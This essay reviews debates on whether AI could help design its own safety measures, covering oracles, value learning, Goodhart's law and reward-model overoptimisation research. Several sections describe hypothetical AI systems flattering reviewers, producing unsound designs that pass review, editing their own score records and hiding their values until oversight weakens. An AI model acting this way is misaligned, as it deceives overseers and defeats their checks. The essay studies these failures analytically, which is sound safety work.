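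If people could simply build whatever the oracle described, making the oracle cannot be much easier than making a Friendly AI. The first step of a plan that starts with building the oracle is therefore nearly as hard as the problem the plan is meant to solve.

This is a sound comparison of difficulty, but it does not show who has to do the work, which is what matters for the bootstrapping argument. An oracle might learn most of what it needs from data, without its makers writing it down or understanding it. They would still have to make it interpret "right" as they meant it, rather than report what most speakers call right or what the person asking would like to hear. Yudkowsky's example also uses about the most demanding question possible. An oracle that finds errors in a safety proof need not know the right thing to do in every situation, so the comparison does not show that building one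 is FAI-complete.

Yudkowsky thought that clever proposals of this kind usually hide the original problem in "Step 2". His example was an oracle told to affect the world only through its answers, with an infinite penalty for any other effect. But any computer has other effects. A spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room, and chaotic processes such as the weather can amplify tiny disturbances.

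If an option has probability *p* of causing a forbidden effect and is otherwise worth *u*, its expected value is (1 − *p*)*u* + *p*(−∞), which is minus infinity for any *p* above zero. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some such probability, so all options score the same and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. A finite penalty avoids this problem, but the designers must then specify which effects matter and how much, which depends on what people value.

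Yudkowsky did not claim that an oracle was impossible. In the comments he wrote that he reconsidered the idea every year or so, because Bostrom thought it might be important, and asked himself how much safety it would add. He preferred to call it a "Friendly Oracle AI", since its makers would still have to do all of the theoretical work.

### Why the seed cannot borrow its later understanding

Rob Bensinger, who later worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, wrote the 2013 post *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in response to an essay by Loosemore. He imagined someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. This person reasons that the superintelligence must have been smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and that nobody built it to be malicious. They overlook the possibility that it understood the wish perfectly but had no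 goal of granting it.

An AI's knowledge of people's values is part of its understanding of the world, which Bensinger expected to be excellent in a superintelligence. But its goals determine how it uses that knowledge. A skilled fraudster, for example, understands exactly what the victim wants and uses that to deceive them. This is the orthogonality thesis applied to knowledge of human values.

Bensinger thought it might be possible to give the AI the goal of doing what people mean, but saw no reason to expect this to be easy. Programmers can't simply tell a seed AI to start understanding people, because it may not yet understand that instruction. There may also be no single method for working out what every kind of sentence means, and meaning could be a harder subject than ethics.

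His main argument is that people must write the seed AI before it becomes a superintelligence that understands their values better than they do, so they cannot use that understanding to write it. They also cannot count on the superintelligence to correct their mistakes afterwards, because it will judge any correction by the goals that developed from the seed.

The programmers could try to avoid this by telling the seed, "When you understand Friendliness, adopt it." But they would then have to give the seed a way to recognise Friendliness before either they or the seed fully understood what it is. Suppose they collect 10,000 moral judgements from people and define Friendliness as the theory that agrees with the most judgements. Years later, the system finds three theories that agree with all 10,000 but conflict in cases nobody asked about. It can predict which theory the programmers would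 prefer, but their criterion gives all three the same score, so something else will decide between them, perhaps which theory is easiest to put into practice.

The programmers might foresee this and add, "If theories tie, adopt the one we would have chosen." The seed then needs a criterion for what they would have chosen. It could be what they would say if asked tomorrow, what they would say after ten years of thought, or what a computer model of them predicts. These answers may differ, and an AI that can influence the programmers can influence what they say tomorrow.

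Further instructions have the same difficulty until one of them specifies the programmers' intentions accurately enough to be safe to follow. Bensinger agreed that an AI with such an instruction would improve itself in the right direction, but argued that whoever found the instruction would already have solved the problem they hoped to hand to the AI.

Bensinger treated Friendliness as all or nothing. He assumed that a half-good being that edited its own morality would be at least as likely to become 40 per cent good as 60 per cent. That assumption is doubtful for an AI whose imperfect goals include letting people correct it.

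His argument about feedback was stronger. It is easy to reward a machine for reasoning better, because we can test whether its predictions and programs work. But it is hard to reward it for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas, because nobody has an independent way to check them. An AI that improves itself can therefore become much more capable without getting any better at judging whether its goals are good.

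Good behaviour during development does not show that an AI has acquired the right goals. Sotala describes a person very high on the psychopathy spectrum who believed until a rather late age that other people cried as a deliberate strategy to get sympathy. This person was socially successful, even charismatic, despite misunderstanding why people behaved as they did, and learned the truth when a romantic partner cried in their arms. An AI might also correct its misunderstanding of people eventually, but Sotala points out that it could have settled on other values by then and use its better understanding to hide them.

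Sotala separated two claims that MIRI's writing had conflated. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can do great harm without being hostile to people, by not caring about some things they care about. He expected most people to accept it, since builders pave over anthills without hating ants. The Difficulty Thesis is that making an AI care about human values in the right way is so hard that people may fail even if they take strong precautions. Stories about literal-minded genies support only the Indifference Thesis. By 2015, Sotala defended only a weak form of the Difficulty Thesis, in which values are harder to learn and adopt than most other concepts. He thought that some of the world's brightest people would probably solve the problem if they worked on it seriously and cautiously.

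### Whether a helper must be safe first

Bensinger concluded that people cannot pass "the entire buck" to the AI, because only an AI that they have already made safe will be safe to ask for help. If so, the bootstrapping argument is circular, because people would need a safety design to build the AI that is supposed to provide one.

Using an AI to help design safety is circular only if the helper must be as safe as the system it helps to design. Human researchers show that not every helper must be. None of them is Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, and few people would trust any one of them with unlimited power. They can still do useful safety research because their abilities are limited, colleagues can question their work, and they have to live with the consequences. How safe a helper needs to be depends on how much harm it could do if it went wrong.

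A limited AI helper can avoid the circularity in the same way. A program that searches for errors in code, or for the part of a neural network that produces a certain behaviour, may have no worrying goals and no means of pursuing them. Bensinger's word "entire" allows for this, and he said people could delegate most problems.

An AI weak enough to be harmless may also be too weak to produce the safety design. The bootstrapping argument works only if there is a range of ability in which an AI can do research that people cannot, but still cannot defeat its supervisors. The circularity argument does not rule out such a range. It may be easier to find for an AI that is very good at mathematics but poor at predicting people than for one that is good at everything.

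People could also check the helper's work, since they do not need to trust whoever wrote a design if they can recognise a good one. When a commenter on Bensinger's post made this point, another raised Yudkowsky's worry about a tool AI's explanations, that the system would choose its output for its effect on the reader. This objection assumes an AI with plans for the world outside the conversation, and it is much weaker against a helper whose only goal is to solve the problem in front of it. Such a helper could still produce a bad design, and people would have to be able to recognise that it was bad.

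A helper might also be indifferent to everything except its task. If it did not care what anyone later did with its design, it would have no reason to plant a flaw. This indifference is much more restricted than that of Sotala's AI, which wants something from the world and does not mind what happens to people while it gets it. A helper that wants a high score for its design might come to want control over the scoring, and its makers would have to rule that out. With a very powerful helper, they would again face Yudkowsky's problem of specifying which effects on the world are allowed.

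An indifferent helper has no motive for sabotage, but it can still produce bad designs because it has no concern for safety. Its designs will be only as good as the criterion it works to, which the people who asked for help still have to supply.

So the circularity argument is a sound objection to handing the whole problem to a powerful, unchecked AI, but not to getting help from AI in general. Conitzer's point about the work of building the helper still stands, though.

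### What language models' understanding shows

In his argument about time, Bensinger assumed that people would have to fix an AI's goals before it could understand them. Large language models, however, understood ordinary instructions well while they were still far too weak to threaten anyone, and their developers could use that understanding in later training.

Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that people at MIRI should think alignment is easier than they once did. His evidence was that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, usually did what people intended even when their words could mean something else, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He compared this with a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps going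 until it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

Barnett's claim concerned what MIRI called value identification, a problem that lies between understanding human values and caring about them. He said that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, and that he was not claiming GPT-4 cared about them. To solve value identification, people need a function they can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is. An AI's understanding of values is not enough, because the AI might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, and Barnett thought they were approaching those of an average person. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".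 Getting an AI to pursue the outcomes that function rates highly would remain a separate problem.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said he had always distinguished making an AI's beliefs accurate from shaping its preferences, and thought only the second was hard in theory. People on both sides had cited his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building and a wish-granting device can satisfy the wish in ways that harm her. He later added a note saying that the essay is about how complex human values are, and that this complexity matters because of what people must get an AI to want.

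Much of the exchange was about what MIRI had said years before, though Barnett thought its current arguments mattered more. Another participant summarised his position as follows. If values are complicated, a description of them is long, and the whole description is unlikely to end up in an AI's goals by luck. But once GPT-4 exists, a programmer can write a very short instruction to ask it what is good. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate.

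One critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it makes progress on alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger is slower than the AI, knows nothing about the decision and could not absorb all the relevant details. A language model inside the AI could share its knowledge and follow its reasoning at every step. This answers the practical complaint but leaves open why the AI would act on the advice, and whether the advice would stay good once a powerful system was searching for outcomes that the model rates highly.

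Soares argued that sensible answers to everyday dilemmas did not identify a goal that would remain good if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could. He thought most people could not name such a goal directly either, though careful people might describe it indirectly, for example as whatever humanity would want after long reflection. An AI following such a description could reach very different results depending on whether it consulted people or a language model's imperfect picture of them, because small errors about how people reflect could grow into large differences in what they finally choose.

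This limits what Barnett's evidence shows but doesn't cancel it. A value function about as good as an average person's judgement could help people reject many bad plans, and a limited helper might need nothing better, but maximising it would be risky.

Knowing and caring are also less clearly separate in language models than in Bensinger's post. Some participants asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Stephen McAleese pointed to how developers train such models. They take a trained language model and turn it into a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score the main model's answers. What the language model already knows about people therefore helps determine which behaviour the training rewards. Anthropic has gone further, with a method in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles and then trains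 on the improved versions. The model's understanding of a sentence such as "be honest" then directly helps shape its later behaviour.

This means that programmers no longer have to write a criterion from nothing for Bensinger's instruction to adopt Friendliness. They can use a model's existing grasp of the word, test it on thousands of cases and correct it before the model becomes dangerous. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged that neither of them had predicted such language ability so early, and that it changed some of their expectations. Yudkowsky thought it a small reason for hope, but he saw a much larger reason for pessimism in how little people understand of what happens inside models produced by deep learning.

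The evidence therefore supports the first premise of the argument from capability, and does so earlier than the argument requires. It also weakens the assumption that people must choose an AI's goals before it can understand them. It does not prove the missing premise, because a model can understand a request for a safe design and still have learned to aim at something else. Vojta Kovarik, another participant, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the real problem was making powerful AI care robustly, so that its concern for people would carry over to new situations, survive much stronger optimisation and not compete with other goals.

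In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares spend a chapter arguing that developers don't get the goals they train for. They compare training with natural selection, which shaped people to leave descendants but produced people who use contraception. A critic responded by citing the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought animal breeding was a better comparison. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expected they would have got both, at least across the range of behaviour that people show today. He thought the process might keep working until far beyond present human ability if the smartest of the friendly people in each generation carefully ran the breeding of the next.

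This is the bootstrapping argument again, with each generation helping to choose its successor's goals. Unlike Bensinger's post, it gives a reason to expect training to produce some real concern for what people want. But breeders select for the behaviour they see, and Sotala had noticed that many people behave well mainly because others hold them to account. An AI could likewise learn which answers about its values help it while people can still punish it, and stop giving those answers once people cannot.

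## How a request for a safety design can yield designs that only look safe

If designs that only look safe score well on the criterion an AI is using, it will produce them even if it has no wish to harm anyone. The usual example is an AI that makes paperclips, though writers have drawn two different lessons from it.

### Two readings of the paperclip example

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal, and converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* defines the goal precisely, with the value of an outcome proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The billionth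 paperclip is therefore worth as much as the first, so the AI always has a reason to make more.

People often retell this as a story about a factory owner who tells an AI to make paperclips. The AI does exactly that, and the mistake lies in the instruction. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older page on the forum's wiki, points out that a more valuable goal would be no safer, since an AI whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could do so by vaporising everyone. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the AI's goal system. He did not specify the mistake or mention a factory owner.

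The page's successor, LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, reports that Yudkowsky has since said he meant a failure of inner alignment. In this kind of failure, people try to give the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to them. The factory story instead describes what researchers call a failure of outer alignment, in which people fail to give the AI the right goal. The "squiggles" in Yudkowsky's version are tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips and that nobody asked for.

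Both mistakes can happen with safety designs. A company that rewards its AI for every design that reviewers approve has given the wrong instruction, and a better criterion could help. But suppose its criterion is perfect, and every sound design in the training data happens to include a computer-checked proof. The AI may come to value such proofs, whatever they prove. A better criterion would not correct this unless the company also found sound designs without such proofs, or unsound designs with them. "Paperclip factory" is only a descriptive name for either mistake, and does not seem to come from a particular author.

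Bostrom's paper also contains a version of the bootstrapping argument. He wrote that people would not always have to define a superintelligence's goal in detail, because the superintelligence could work out what they really meant. It could estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. That would reduce the risk from a badly worded request. But he warned against complacency about the AI's top-level goal, because everything else depends on it. The paperclip AI could make the same estimate, but would use it only to make paperclips.

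### Training an AI on smiles

Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made an early attempt to work through a case in detail, in an argument that ran from 2001 to 2006. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted machines to love people. Researchers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines, as an innate emotion that rewards whatever makes people happy.

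Hibbard preferred this to rules of conduct such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Rules are always ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine could look for loopholes in them as a lawyer would. He noticed that rewards can have loopholes too. Maximising average happiness, for example, might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. His machines would instead value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

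In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the guidelines from Yudkowsky's institute relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without a rigorous standard for them. This left the definitions to the programmers or the AI itself, and he expected wealthy organisations to choose definitions that served their own interests. He wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules.

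Yudkowsky admitted that his theory was incomplete. He feared selfish definitions less than definitions that did not do what their authors expected. He also denied that government workers could tell whether an AI was safe by looking at its design. If he was right, they could not judge an AI-written design either.

The dispute sharpened in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI risk. He asked whether a network trained on Hibbard's plan would group a tiny picture of a smiley face with real smiling faces. If so, a superintelligence with that network as its values might cover the galaxy in molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory, because the imagined AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one, a distinction that even the simple networks of the time could learn.

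Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. Any computer can detect that two pictures differ by comparing their pixels. Whether both count as smiles depends on a rule for sorting pictures, which the pictures themselves do not contain.

He expanded on this in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* with a story that he warned might not be true. In the story, the US Army trains a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. All the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

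Many different sorting rules can fit the same labelled examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images. A sorting rule gives each image one of two labels, so there are 2^(2^65536) possible rules. Each new labelled photograph eliminates half of the remaining rules. After a million photographs, 2^(2^65536 − 1,000,000) rules still fit every label, and the learner's tendency to favor some rules over others determines which it adopts.

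Taken alone, this count would also imply that a child couldn't learn what a tank is. Children and neural networks both generalise well to ordinary new cases, but the examples give much less guidance about cases unlike any of them. Yudkowsky thought that people reject the molecular smiley face so quickly because they already know they don't want a galaxy full of them, and that knowledge is not in the photographs.

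Hibbard replied that people agree about many classifications, including whether a molecular smiley face is a human being, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. He had by then given up hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he proposed that expressions of human agreement should keep correcting the AI's idea of happiness, and that happiness should then reward its other behaviour. Yudkowsky thought this only introduced another proxy, because an AI that wanted expressions of agreement could manufacture molecular speakers that said "Yes! Good job!"

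Hibbard was right about classification, at least for everyday cases. Modern language models have learned much of the human consensus, as Barnett pointed out about GPT-4. But in his reply, Hibbard treats agreement as something the AI receives directly, when it actually receives a signal of agreement. An AI can know exactly what people would say about the molecular speakers and still build them if its goal is to get the signal.

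*Magical Categories* makes the same point about smiles. It supposes that Hibbard's training works perfectly, so that the AI and Hibbard agree about every human facial expression. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, and it appears to work well. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix a face into a permanent smile and make copies. One reader of the essay added that this AI would have little interest in its programmers' smiles even at the start. Twenty programmers who each smile fifty times a day produce fewer than four million smiles in ten years, while the AI expects to make billions a second, so its main reason to please them would be to gain their trust.

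Arguments of this kind became a pastime on LessWrong. *The Friendly AI Game* invited readers to propose exact goals for an AI so that others could explain how a superintelligence would satisfy them disastrously. It grew out of a suggestion that an AI might be safe if it cared only about one small area, to which somebody objected that it would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area. The game is unfair to the proposer because the critic can give the imagined AI unlimited power, but a safety design can also fail with a much less powerful AI.

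### From the request to the winning design

Suppose a company asks its AI for a design that will keep the next AI safe. The company cannot measure safety directly, so it chooses something it can measure, such as reviewers' approval. The AI may then write many designs and keep the one that scores highest, or training may gradually make high-scoring designs more likely. Either way, the score determines which design is chosen, and the original request has no further influence.

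An AI given a poor criterion for safety designs can still carry out every step competently, so the quality of its work won't reveal the problem. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, compares two mistakes with a satellite navigation device. Connecting its wires wrongly will probably stop it from working at all, whereas typing in the wrong address will make it direct you efficiently to the wrong place. Giving the AI a poor criterion is like typing in the wrong address.

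Even good reviewers can approve mostly unsound designs. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 designs, of which ten are sound. The reviewers approve nine of the ten and find the flaw in 95 per cent of the others. They still approve about 50 unsound designs, so only about 15 per cent of the designs they approve are sound. Now suppose the company trains the AI on their decisions, and the AI learns to write designs with flaws they tend to miss. Eventually half of its unsound designs get through, while the number of sound ones stays the same. The reviewers are as careful as before, but they now approve about 495 unsound designs along with the nine sound ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the approved designs are sound.

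With a formal test, reviewers no longer have to judge each design, but the result depends on what the test covers. The company might demand a proof that the new AI will never take any action on a forbidden list without a person's signature. One design meets this requirement by having the new AI write programs for other computers to run, because the proof covers only the AI's own actions. Another meets it by never doing anything. Both proofs are valid, but the requirement left out part of what the company meant by "safe".

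The company could also reward the AI for the number of designs it produces, which is the criterion closest to a literal paperclip factory. The AI then has an incentive to write one design and change a setting 10,000 times. If the company counts only designs that differ substantially, the AI can vary whatever the comparison detects. A manager is unlikely to choose this criterion for safety, but a research programme partly uses it when it reports its output in papers, experiments or fixed bugs. The designs also take up reviewers' time, since checking 10,000 of them at an hour each would take one person about five years of full-time work.

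### Unsound work, influence and seizure

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task. How far a system can take this with safety designs depends on its capabilities.

All it takes to produce persuasive but unsound designs is a supply of varied designs and a judge who misses some flaws. Even a program that rearranged old designs at random and kept the ones reviewers liked would eventually produce them, without representing the reviewers at all. A more capable AI will find such designs faster, and may sincerely report that they are sound.

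An AI can also raise its score by influencing the judge. Reviewers may ask it questions, and it may learn that confident answers shorten the review, or that praising a reviewer's earlier suggestions makes the next report more favorable. Over several months, it might persuade them that a certain danger is not worth testing for. To do this, the AI needs some way to affect the judge and some feedback about what works. Understanding human psychology and being able to plan make influence more effective, but neither is essential, since training can reinforce unplanned flattery.

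Seizing the record of the score goes further, because the score then no longer depends on any judge. Omohundro's chess robot did this when it added to its count of wins without playing. *Superintelligence 12* explains that Bostrom calls this "wireheading", in which an AI whose goal is to maximise a reward signal manipulates the signal directly. The system must be able to change the record, or gain that ability, and must discover how to do it, either by accident during training or by understanding how its score reaches it. If its goal extends into the future, instrumental convergence also gives it a reason to stop people from changing the record back.

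Precautions against an AI seizing control of its score do little to prevent the other failures. A company can keep its scores on a computer that the AI cannot reach and still receive only unsound designs. Seizure may also be easier to notice, because an AI that controls its own score no longer needs good safety designs to score well and may stop writing them, except as cover. Persuasive but unsound work involves no suspicious act to discover. Even the weakest systems can produce it, so it is the failure most likely to affect a modest bootstrapping plan that keeps its AI helpers limited and closely watched.

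### What selection does to a score

A simple model shows how much a flawed score matters. Suppose each design has a true quality *V*, and reviewers give it the score *S* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is their error. Assume that *V* and *E* are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About one design in 44 then has a quality above 2.

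The variances of independent quantities add, so *S* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from the standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the best score among 100 designs averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. *V* and *E* have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so each contributes half of this on average, and the winning design has an expected quality of only about 1.77.

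| Designs in the pool | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality of the best design in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Under these assumptions, the winning design is far better than the average one, and searching through more designs improves it further. But the reviewers give it a score twice as high as its true quality, and the difference grows as more designs are searched.

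The difference matters if safety has a threshold. Suppose a design is safe to build only if its quality is above 4. In a pool of a million designs, about 32 will be safe. The highest-scoring design will be one of them only about 22 per cent of the time, even though its score will be close to 7.

Larger errors make the search less useful. If the error has standard deviation *σ*, the winner's expected quality is the value in the last column of the table divided by √(1 + *σ*²). With *σ* = 3, the expected quality is 0.79 for 100 designs and 1.54 for a million. The company would do better to choose among 100 designs with the original reviewers than among a million with these less accurate ones.

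More search can even make the result worse if the error sometimes takes enormous values. Such values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one, where they are so rare that they hardly matter. Suppose *V* is still normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*². Then one error in 100 is above 10, and one in a million is above 1,000.

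In a pool of a million designs, the largest error averages about 1,800 and the next largest about 900. Quality hardly ever falls outside the range from −5 to 5, so it almost never affects which design wins. The winner's expected quality is about 0.003, practically the same as that of a design picked at random. It is about 0.3 for a pool of 100 and higher still for a pool of ten. As the pool grows from 100 to a million designs, the winning score rises from around 18 to around 1,800.

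Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved related results for language model training in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour while it learns to score well. When the error is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward, stay within any limit on that movement, and be no more useful than it was at the start. It does this by producing an output with a huge error just often enough. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty makes the model more useful without limit.

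Which case applies to safety designs is an empirical question. The paper's measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails. A panel that scores designs out of ten also cannot produce an error of 1,800, but it may give many flawed designs the same top score as the sound ones. The clearest source of a huge error is a record that the AI can edit, because it can then enter any number.

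### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation now called Goodhart's law in 1975, about British monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways a measure can fail when it is optimized. They call the normal case above "regressional", because choosing the highest score also selects for error. The winner therefore always looks better than it is, but this does not make selection useless.

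In an "extremal" failure, a relation that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. People who smile more are usually happier, but we can't infer that someone is happy from a smile that a machine holds in place. Similarly, reviewers may have learned to judge designs written by people. A strong search can produce designs unlike any they have seen, and their judgement of those designs may be useless.

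A "causal" failure occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it indicates. Suppose that careful researchers tend to produce sound designs and to include a long section on possible attacks. Such sections are then correlated with sound designs, but only because both result from the researchers' care. An AI rewarded for approval can add the section to an unsound design without making the design sound.

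"Adversarial" failures require another agent with goals of its own. Once a company announces how it will judge safety designs, an AI that wants its successor to share its goals has reason to pick a design that passes the test and also serves those goals. Because the AI only needs to pass, limiting how high it tries to score would not stop it.

The selection calculation doesn't cover this last case, because it assumes the error is accidental and unrelated to what the AI wants. The other failures don't require an AI with its own aims and can occur in any search for high scores.

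### Over-optimised reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People's judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

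They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected, as with the designs above. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers described these curves with a distance *d*, which measures how far optimisation has moved the answers away from the model's original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling this divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with the natural logarithm. The gain in gold score was close to

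*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted separately for each method. The first expression is largest at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and beyond that point more search does harm. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the score fell.

In the table, which assumes independent normal errors, the winner's expected quality stays close to *d* and keeps growing with it. Choosing the best of 100 gives *d* = 1.90 and an expected quality of 1.77, and choosing the best of a million gives *d* = 3.58 and an expected quality of 3.44. In the experiments, the term *βd*² eventually reversed the gain, so the proxies' errors cannot have been independent normal noise. They were worse in the unusual answers that strong optimisation found, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's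 law.

These models were small by current standards, and the gold model was only a stand-in for people, so little can be inferred about present systems from the constants. Later work has found the same pattern in other settings, as well as some partial remedies. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) observed a similar rise and fall with methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

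Thomas Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several proxies and optimised cautiously wherever the proxies disagreed. In a set-up like OpenAI's, this almost eliminated the decline for best-of-*n* sampling. In *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because all the proxies in an ensemble sometimes made the same error. A company that has five AI reviewers judge each safety design should expect the same problem if it trained all five on similar data.

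### Weak search and good measures

An AI's safety designs need not be bad. In the normal case, the design that reviewers rate highest out of 100 is much better than an average one, and reducing the reviewers' error brings it close to the best available. With *σ* = 1/3, its expected quality is 2.38, compared with 2.51 for the best design. People can also use a rough score to draw up a shortlist, then examine those designs much more carefully. Moderate optimisation also improved the answers in OpenAI's experiments.

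An AI can produce a design that only looks safe without searching for the highest score. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objected that paperclip maximisers have little to do with how anyone will build real minds, and cited the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people "satisfice", meaning that they accept an option that is good enough. Limits on optimisation, one of the proposed remedies, would keep an AI away from the strangest designs, but they would not help much if sound designs are rare and the measure often misses flaws. In the example of the 1,000 designs, a company that stopped at the first approved one would still have only a 15 per cent chance of a sound design.

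How much search is safe depends on how good the measure is, and a company cannot learn that from the measure's own scores. OpenAI's researchers could see where the gold score peaked because they had built the gold model and could use it to score every answer. A company with many safety designs has no such model, so it would have to check some of the designs in another way.

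## Whether people can check a design they could not have written

People can check which of an AI's safety designs are sound only if they can recognise a sound design they could not have written themselves. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022), who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, puts this premise more generally, saying that evaluation is easier than generation. If he is right, people can leave much of the research to AI and spend their time judging the results.

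Leike finds many cases in which people can judge what they could not do themselves. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. But in his example of nutritional supplements, buyers cannot judge quality without expensive laboratory equipment, so the market is full of products that lack the benefits they claim.

### Where checking is easier

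Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 1,022,117 takes some work. If you divide by each prime number in turn, the first that works is the 169th, 1,009. Checking the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a quick way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, but any laptop can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

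Mathematical proofs written in a formal language are similar. A program called a proof checker compares each line with the rules of logic.

A program is easy to check when a tester can try every possible input. A program that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs. Two 64-bit numbers give about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all, so the tester can try only a sample.

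Checking an answer is easy when somebody has stated exactly what counts as correct and a short check covers everything in that statement. A wrong answer then fails the check, however well its author presents it.

People can check some parts of a safety design, which may include proofs or predictions that can be tested on existing models. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. He hopes that doing a great deal of this work would help people to safely automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research. But whether the whole design is safe depends on how a more capable system will behave in situations that have not yet arisen, and nobody has stated exactly what "safe" requires.

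Leike's closest comparison is academic peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and committees can also agree by making the same mistakes.

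Leike also gives counterexamples. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether encrypted data is a picture of a dog. When he used the signature example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round. They are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them. Cryptographers designed them to have that property, and people could ask an AI for designs in a form that is easy to check.

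### What a proof of safety leaves to check

Suppose an AI designs its successor and offers a proof that the successor will never tell its operators anything it believes to be false. People have to check that the proof is valid, that its assumptions describe the real system, and that the property it proves is the one they want.

A proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid. Without one, even experts make mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about a method for supervising AI. The first version defined a key condition using the wrong kind of probability, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

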